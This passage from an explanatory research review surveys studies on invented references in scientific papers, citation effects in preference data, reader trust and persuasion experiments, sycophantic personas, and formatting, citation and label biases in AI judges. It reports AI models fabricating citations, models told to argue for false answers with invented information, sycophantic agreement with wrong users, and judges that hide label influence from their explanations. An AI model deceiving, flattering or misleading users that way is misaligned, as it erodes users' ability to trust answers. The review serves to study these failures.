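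Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in another 2.5 million papers by looking up each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references match nothing because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the unmatched rate from before language models as a baseline and attributed the excess to invention. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. Extending the trend to December, they estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025.

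The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. The statistical estimate of 0.27% is about one reference in 370, whereas the Lancet audit's 4,046 out of 97.1 million is one in 24,000. Fabrication increased over the period of the Lancet audit, but that explains only a factor of about two. Most of the gap probably comes from the method. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which publishers and databases assign to real articles. An invented article has neither unless the model invents that too, so their audit misses many of the most likely fakes, and the Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. The statistical estimate includes those fakes, but it depends on the assumption that ordinary errors stayed as common as before.

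Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields). This makes a link to language models plausible, though neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, among mostly real ones, and reviewers rarely removed them. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published version.

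Counts from single fields show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nonexistent references in nearly 300 of them, half from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

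Automatic citation checkers are not yet good enough to settle individual cases. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 but also 36 of the 71 sound references, so it flagged problem references at only about 1.9 times the rate of sound ones. HalRef, which expects papers in one conference's format, flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two in this test.

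### What voters and researchers prefer

Developers train models on people's choices between answers, so it matters whether people prefer answers whose citations support the claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a public website where users asked a question and compared answers from two models with web search. For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline split the answers into claims, opened the cited pages and labeled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then added the counts of each kind of citation to the Bradley-Terry formula.

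The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-standard-deviation advantage in either kind raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 1,534 comparisons from the same data in which both answers cited news. It found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources was significantly related to the votes.

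These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. The irrelevant citations also included close misses, such as pages from which the model had drawn a slightly different claim, and few users would spot those. But a reward model can learn from such votes even if the citations did not influence them. If it learned these coefficients, tuning with β = 0.1 in the earlier formula would multiply the odds of an answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations by about 15, compared with about 17 for supporting citations.

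Researchers voted differently from Search Arena's users. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The two models being compared received the same passages from papers and wrote plain text with citations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win votes (coefficient 0.155), while those with more irrelevant or contradicting citations, which the analysis combined, tended to lose them (−0.154). The total number of citations hardly mattered (0.039, compared with 0.209 in Search Arena).

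Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of these researchers' choices, so their study is not independent evidence about who prefers what. They allowed for answer length, differences in content, the models and the subject, and separated the number of citations from their diversity:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites each of two papers twice, for 4 citations in total, has a diversity of 1, and so does an answer that cites each of them five times, for a total of 10. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

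This may not contradict SciArena's small positive coefficient for the number of citations, because if diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited. The researchers may have disliked the repetition and not minded additional sources. In a second dataset with only 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues again found a preference for fewer and more diverse citations. Those annotators also penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

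### How AI judges weigh the same citations

Hou and colleagues then gave the SciArena answers to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | Not significant |
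| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | Prefers longer |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant | Prefers longer |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant | Prefers longer |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | Negligible |

All four judge models favored diverse citations about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. They disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, reacted to it far more strongly than the people did. In the smaller dataset, none of the models shared the annotators' strong aversion to mismatched citations. Developers who replaced the researchers with one of these judges would therefore train a model towards different citation habits, and those habits would depend on the judge.

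The judges did react to damaged references, but much more to altered text than to links to the wrong page. When Hou and colleagues changed publication years or shuffled the words in titles, preference for the damaged answer fell by 6 to 20 points. Wrong but possible years lowered it more than future years did, though a careful reader would have found future years more suspicious. Swapping the web addresses so that each title led to the wrong page lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

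### Trust in random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in ChatGPT's answers. In March 2024, 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were search results for that answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions.

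Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. In the regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.12.

Even that reduction is hard to explain. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw a link's address only if they moved the mouse over its number. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Without doing so, they had no way of knowing that the links were random. For the checked answers alone to cause an average loss of 0.27, people would have had to rate them almost 3 points lower, but their mean rating of 7.55 was only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are, so the reduction is a weaker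 finding than the low rate of checking.

This low rate of checking helps reconcile the studies. Access to the sources cannot fully explain the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, because people who are given links may not open them. Expertise probably matters more, since a researcher can often tell from the author, year and subject whether a paper is relevant, while a layperson has to open and read the page. None of the studies varied how much time people had, so the effect of time is unknown.

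Differences in study design could also explain part of the contrast. SciArena combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so its negative coefficient is hard to compare with Search Arena's positive one. Its models also worked from the same passages, so a model that misused them may have written a worse answer overall, and the researchers may have voted against that answer without examining the citation. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to show the same answers, with good and bad citations swapped at random, to researchers and laypeople with and without access to the sources.

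## How people misjudge expert-sounding answers

To find the error in answer B, the doctor would have to know what a p-value means, which is what the doctor asked. Anyone who asks a question because they don't know the answer has the same problem and has to rely on signs of expertise, so readers who don't open a citation are not necessarily careless.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model can do. We assume that a friend who is fussy about correcting grammar is also good at building sentences, and people make similar inferences about language models. A reader who sees answer B use "null hypothesis" and "effect size" correctly may well assume that the definition is correct too.

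### Liking, believing and acting

A reader may like an answer for its politeness or completeness, believe it is probably right, or act on it, for example by changing their own answer or taking a different dose. Most studies measure only one or two of these reactions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on a similar distinction from human-factors research, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice.

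In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw a warning about the risks of using language models for health information reported less trust in the models, but their confidence in deciding when to use one hardly differed from other people's (3.85 and 3.97 on a five-point scale). A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help a reader tell them apart.

### What readers infer from an explanation

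In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The participants did not see the model's internal probability, so they had to judge from the text and what they already knew.

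The researchers measured how well a set of confidence ratings separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the models' internal probabilities with the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations.

| Model | AUC of internal probability | AUC of readers' estimates |
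|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, and very little of it reached the readers.

Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected a higher success rate would have been overconfident whatever the explanations said. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because a reader who is too confident about every answer can still be more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

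In a second experiment, the models explained their answers in nine styles, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Readers judged an answer less likely to be correct when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and more likely when it began with "I am sure", so they understood the wording. Longer explanations also raised their estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and its certainty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The long explanations also gave more reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, but readers did no better with them even though the extra reasons should have given them more to check.

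Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A well-placed hedge can alert readers to a doubtful answer without giving them the right one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked it up or asked someone.

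### Tone, labels and planted errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice specific errors. Each of 800 people read one explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. The researchers planted errors in some sound explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They separately varied the tone, using hedges such as "perhaps" in some versions and phrases such as "without doubt" in others.

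| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot, probably because readers had to notice something that wasn't there. Readers who missed an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 compared with 3.23).

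Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone hardly changed their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, detection averages about 58% across the three kinds of error, so the lower figures for tone must also cover explanations without errors, and count false alarms as well as real detections. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that the confident tone did make readers miss some real errors.

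Explicit confidence labels had a small effect in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). People rated the accuracy of chatbot answers at 3.77 on average if the label showed high confidence and 3.62 if it showed low confidence. When the researchers revealed which answers were correct, trust fell slightly more after high-confidence labels. Overstated confidence may therefore reduce trust in a system somewhat, but only if readers find out that its answer was wrong.

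*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from labels naming the writer. In the experiment, 505 people rated the logic of comments on news articles, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. People saw the same comments labeled as written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI help, or by AI with human help, or with no label. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored about 3.4 when the label named a human as the main writer and between 2.4 and 2.6 otherwise. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who saw the human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

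None of these experiments varied technical vocabulary while keeping the claims, length and tone the same, so they don't show how much specialist language persuades readers by itself.

### Advice from models told to argue

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured whether people changed their own answers after talking to a model. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The researchers had chosen hard questions, and people in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size. The answer is day 9, but many people are tempted to say day 5.

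Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most conditions the advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, a mixed advisor on two and an unhelpful advisor on none. On the fifth question, the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer on that question.

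| Experiment and advisor | Told the right answer after each question? | Participant's view before the fifth discussion | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | Confident and right | 25% | – | 6% |
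| 3: one-line hint | No | Confident and right | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: model | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants and differed only in whether participants received feedback. People who received feedback followed the helpful advisor more than the unhelpful one, but four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to people who didn't. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 420 people randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and had the same result. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the unhelpful advisor.

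The 67% are people whom a model with a perfect record talked out of a correct answer, so the figure represents a failure. On the fifth question of the third experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer, and participants had been 95% sure of the right one on average. Feedback had taught them how reliable the model had been, but it didn't help them judge its new argument.

To estimate how many people would have switched anyway, Jones and colleagues use

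chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

A participant who is 95% confident beforehand would switch by chance 2.5% of the time, far less often than the 38% and 48% who did. In the first experiment, confidence on the fifth question averaged 21%, so about 40% would have switched by chance. That makes the high percentages in the first two experiments less striking than they look.

People who were unsure were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Across the four experiments, arguing for a true answer rather than a false one gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident and 17 points when they were 90% confident. The advantage grew mostly because people who had been right were harder to persuade when they were more confident. But on these questions, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

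People's trust in the model also didn't always match whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, people rated the unhelpful model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its last answer. In the third, people without feedback often resisted the model's false arguments on earlier questions but were no more wary of it on the fifth. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

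In the fourth experiment, the model won agreement in 83% of all discussions, compared with 65% for human advisors. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematical arguments in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people, but neither difference proves what made it persuasive. When the model and the participant initially disagreed, the model succeeded more often in conversations with flattery and less often in those with appeals to authority. The link between appeals to authority and lower success disappeared when the researchers accounted for the model's other tactics. The model also appealed to authority more when people disagreed with it, so the appeals may have been a response to resistance. These conversations provide no evidence that naming an authority persuades people.

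The researchers chose the models' answers, so these experiments measure how well people detect errors but not how often assistants make them. Participants trusted the model from the start. That would be sensible with an ordinary assistant that is usually right about such questions, though they would risk accepting its errors. Real users may be more careful than the participants, who had no financial incentive to be right and, in the first three experiments, were mostly undergraduates in their early twenties. But real users seldom learn the right answer within minutes.

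### Answers people like

An assistant that maintains a correct answer has to disagree with users who are wrong, and they may dislike this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini four personas. An objective persona put accuracy above agreement, two sycophantic ones agreed with the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on neutral exam questions. A simulated user then repeatedly argued for wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective persona, 59.6% for the baseline, and 44.7% and 8.7% for the sycophantic ones.

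In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona received 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. People also found the objective persona less respectful than any of the others. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal.

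These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the participants never saw the tests on which the objective persona did best. The prompts also changed how warmly the model wrote as well as how much it agreed, so a warmer objective persona might have received better ratings. In another study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the personas, and the objective persona's less agreeable manner did not noticeably affect the quality of the final emails.

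In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how satisfied people were with answers and how accurate they thought those answers were. The researchers took 36 questions from TruthfulQA and produced a correct answer, a deliberately false answer and a refusal for each. They showed each of 599 participants 18 questions, with one of the three replies to each. Participants rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones on a five-point scale, so they could partly tell the difference. They were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals.

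Judging by the reported averages, people rated their satisfaction with a false answer roughly 1.6 points higher than with a refusal, about twice the 0.75-point gap between correct and false answers. If raters in preference tuning chose the same way, a reward model would learn to favor a guess over an admission of ignorance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusals, though, because most people saw only a short statement that the system could not answer, or a vague reason, in response to questions that a good assistant should be able to answer. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but it made no significant difference when refusals were more frequent.

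Participants also thought that false answers sounded more confident than refusals. If a system sometimes refused, they rated its remaining answers no more accurate, even though a system that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. They may have had good reason, because half of the answers in this experiment were false whether or not the system ever refused.

### When expertise protects readers

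Knowing the specific point in question clearly protects a reader from a wrong answer that sounds expert. A statistician who knows the definition of a p-value will reject answer B, however well it reads. It is far less clear how much general familiarity with a subject helps.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people who expected to do well on a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others). Jones and colleagues found that people who rated their expertise higher gave more correct answers beforehand but were no harder to persuade. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly better. Both studies relied on self-ratings, and only 3% of the expertise ratings in the second were "advanced". They show that feeling knowledgeable does little to help people judge answers or resist persuasion,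 but they did not test specialists.

None of these studies gave the same answers to both laypeople and specialists with confirmed knowledge of the topic, so they only hint at how the two groups' judgments differ. The researchers who voted in SciArena penalized poor citations more than the general public in Search Arena did, but the two groups judged different answers. The crowd workers in *The False Promise* preferred or accepted most of a weak model's answers, but no specialists rated the same answers. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues knew Python but still approved nearly half of the tuned model's wrong programs, though they had only ten minutes for each.

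Prior knowledge can also make people doubt a correct answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less confident and asked more follow-up questions when a chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the right answers may have gone against people's intuition. Similarly, a doctor who learned the popular misreading of p-values as a student could think answer A is wrong because answer B matches what they already believe.

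## How AI judges misjudge expert-sounding answers

An AI judge has an advantage over the doctor who asked about p = 0.03, because a strong model has seen the definition of a p-value many times and can usually tell that answer B is wrong. It loses this advantage only when a question goes beyond its knowledge or when it gives a verdict without checking the claims. But its mistakes can have wider effects than a reader's, because developers use AI judges to rank models and to grade answers in training.

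### How a judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge usually gets a prompt with a question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better answer. It writes "A", "B" or "tie", often with a short explanation. It predicts the verdict from everything in the prompt, as it does any other text, so headings, citations and the order of the answers can all affect the verdict.

Models probably learn to associate expertise markers with quality at more than one stage of training. In pretraining text, careful specialist writing tends to have more of these markers than careless writing, and preference tuning can strengthen the association. The studies below measure which answers judges choose, so they cannot separate the effects of these stages.

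A simple formula, adapted from the one for reward models, describes the result:

P(judge picks the first answer) = σ(a · Δsubstance + b · Δmarker + c)

Each Δ is the first answer's value minus the second's, and c is the advantage of coming first. A judge that can check the answers has a large a, while a judge that relies on markers has a large b.

### Changing one marker at a time

The paired test measures b by making Δsubstance zero. Researchers take an answer, produce a second version that differs only in one marker, and ask the judge to choose. They then swap the order and ask again. An unbiased judge would call the pair a tie or, if it had to choose, pick each version half the time. The usual score is

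bias = P(picks the version with the marker) − P(picks the version without it)

Suppose researchers have 100 correct answers like answer A, each written once as a plain paragraph and once with headings and bullet points, and a judge picks the formatted version 80 times when it comes first and 60 times when it comes second. The bias is +0.60 when the formatted version comes first and +0.20 when it comes second, or +0.40 on average. Testing only the first order would have overstated the average by half. In the formula, these results give a b of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.5.

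A preference for formatting does little harm on questions the judge can check, but a lot on questions it can't. Suppose a judge with a bias of +0.40 compares a correct plain answer with a wrong formatted one, and the order of the answers has no effect. If a = 4, it picks the correct answer about 96% of the time. If a = 0, because it cannot tell which answer is right, it picks the correct one about 29% of the time. A bias of +0.40 therefore does not mean that the judge gets 40% of its verdicts wrong.

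### Formatted and plain answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of its answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Two people also chose between the versions for 30 of the questions.

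| Judge | Bias towards Markdown, all topics | Math | Creative writing | Chose Markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

Four of the judges clearly preferred the formatted version. GPT-4o was close to neutral overall, but it favored Markdown for factual questions and plain prose for creative writing.

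The comparison with people is weak because one of the two annotators was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. With so few choices, the true human rate could be as high as 70%. Even that is well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models. Llama's 73% is closer, but Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and chose the plain version only once.

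The judges disagreed when the extra length was only filler. Llama and the Gemini models favored the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). All five could recognize useful length, choosing a complete answer over one cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

### Which remedies worked

Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also tried a combined method: the judge reasons, scores five criteria and sees the answers in both orders. If its two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie.

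The combined method matched people's choices best in 400 comparisons of chatbot answers. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, with no clear change for the other two. Yet the method hardly changed the preference for Markdown, which remained at 0.73 in Claude and 0.74 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have thought the judges much improved and missed this bias.

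The best remedy also depends on the task. On 200 harder pairs, in which one answer was clearly better but the worse one had attractive surface features, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, because it discarded correct verdicts.

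Newer judges have less need of the swap. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

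If adding a cue changes 12 of 100 verdicts and simple repetition changes 4, the excess is 8 points. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of at most 6 points in the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 in the two older ones. Soumik had found almost no effect of order in GPT-4o, but he gave the judge two identical answers and let it call a tie. A judge can pass such a test and still be swayed by order when it must choose between different answers.

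The 2026 judges also marked down good answers that contained padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Several of the newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues had also shifted toward penalizing padding.

### Research ideas in different styles

Formatting is only one part of an expert register. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in several ways, for example with more words, a grander vision, greater confidence or more emphasis on novelty. Other versions changed the substance by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Some combined both kinds of change, such as a flawed idea in confident prose. Each idea had 15 versions, including the original and two neutral rewrites.

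AI judges scored every version of each idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Across four general-purpose judges, the score of a restyled idea differed from that of a neutral paraphrase by an average of 0.57 points in either direction. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points, which is reasonable if some styles are harder to read. Feasibility scores changed by 0.70, although more confident wording does not make an experiment easier to run. Restyling also replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30.

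These figures probably overstate the effect of style. The measure ignores whether a score rose or fell, so random variation in a judge's scores also increases it. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues, Ji and colleagues did not subtract the variation that appears when a judge scores the same text repeatedly. Some rewrites also changed the content. Two annotators found that 93.1% of 320 pairs kept the scientific substance, but only 87.5% of those in the most promotional style did.

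To correct the judges, Ji and colleagues trained a second model, called an extractor, to identify an idea's style and write an instruction for the judge not to reward that style. The table gives averages over three settings, in which the judge was given no other papers, a fixed set from the field, or papers retrieved for the idea being judged. Arrows show the change after adding the extractor.

| Judge | Style sensitivity | Scores the version with better substance higher | Scores a sound plain idea above a weak polished one |
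|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

The extractor helped all four judges recognize substance. Equal scores count as failures, which makes the low starting figures look worse than they are. But average style sensitivity fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, and it rose in the two larger judges. Those judges may have used a wider range of scores with the extractor, which would increase differences of every kind. The extractor may also have learned the particular kinds of rewriting in this benchmark, so it could help less with other texts. Simply telling the judges to consider the influence of style made little difference on average.

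A judge can have low style sensitivity and still be bad at judging quality. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a sensitivity of only 0.08 because it gave nearly everything the same score, and it never scored the better version higher.

### Expert labels and invented citations

A marker can also be a statement about the author. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested labels such as "written by a human expert in the field". They gave six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. A sentence after each pair stated where the two texts supposedly came from. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured the verdict shift, which is the difference in how often a judge picks the first text under the two labelings.

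On the factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points when one answer had the expert label and the other was attributed to "an unknown source". The shift was 7 points when the first answer had a plain "human author" label instead. Neither label appeared in GPT-4o's explanations. The expert result comes from one judge and 100 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Labels that distinguished human authors from language models affected all six judges, by up to 45 points for Gemma 3 27B on stories, and were mentioned in at most 2% of explanations.

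The title's claim is too strong for some other labels. When the labels described authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned the labels in 76% of its explanations on factual questions, and Gemma did so in 58%. Both rarely mentioned them when judging stories, even though Qwen's verdicts on stories shifted by 74 points.

Favoring an expert can be reasonable. If the label were true, it would be some evidence that an answer is correct, especially for a judge that could not check the answer itself. But someone auditing the judge by reading its explanations would not know that the label mattered. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked for the choice first and then for a reason why the chosen answer was better, so the judge was justifying a choice it had already written down.

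Citations are an older example of the same authority bias. In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting could sway both AI and human judges. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 by adding an invented book, web address or quotation to one of two answers being compared. They included eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. When the citation was on the better answer, it affected both these models and the 2026 language models. The 2026 language models reacted to citations at least as much as the 2024 ones did.

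The decision models, however, avoided the cited answers. A typical one was 66% accurate when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer did. Earlier benchmarks mostly put the citation on the worse answer, which makes this aversion look like good judgment. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so avoiding them may have been justified. Only a test with real sources could settle that. The judges that Hou and colleagues tested, by contrast, favored answers with diverse citations, so the direction of the bias may depend on the judge and the kind of citation.

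### A legal examination graded twice

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model, take the 2025 examination. The examining committee graded the three judgments. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then graded the same texts using criteria based on the committee's, along with a key to the correct legal analysis. Each judgment could receive up to 90 points for substance, including 30 for the use of legal provisions, and up to 10 for language.

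| Author of the judgment | Grader | Legal provisions (of 30) | All substance (of 90) | Language (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 30 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 80 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Committee | 0 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | 28 | 82 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Bielik 2.6 | GPT-4o | 28 | 77 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50 points in total. The committee failed all three texts, while GPT-4o gave each at least 85. The committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed on the language of the stronger models' texts but were 50 to 72 points apart on substance. The committee found that the texts cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply. It also found that GPT-4.1's text addressed a legal problem that was not in the case, and one examiner said this text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

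The committee knew that models had written the texts, which may have made it stricter. Its members replied that the judgments were so far below human candidates' work that this made no difference. GPT-4o may have given high scores because of the legal style, or it may give high marks to almost anything, as its 8 points for Bielik's weak language suggest. Having GPT-4o also grade the same legal errors in plain language could have distinguished between these explanations. The study shows that an AI judge can miss serious errors even with an answer key, but one case and three texts are too few to show how often this happens.

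### When formatting is part of quality

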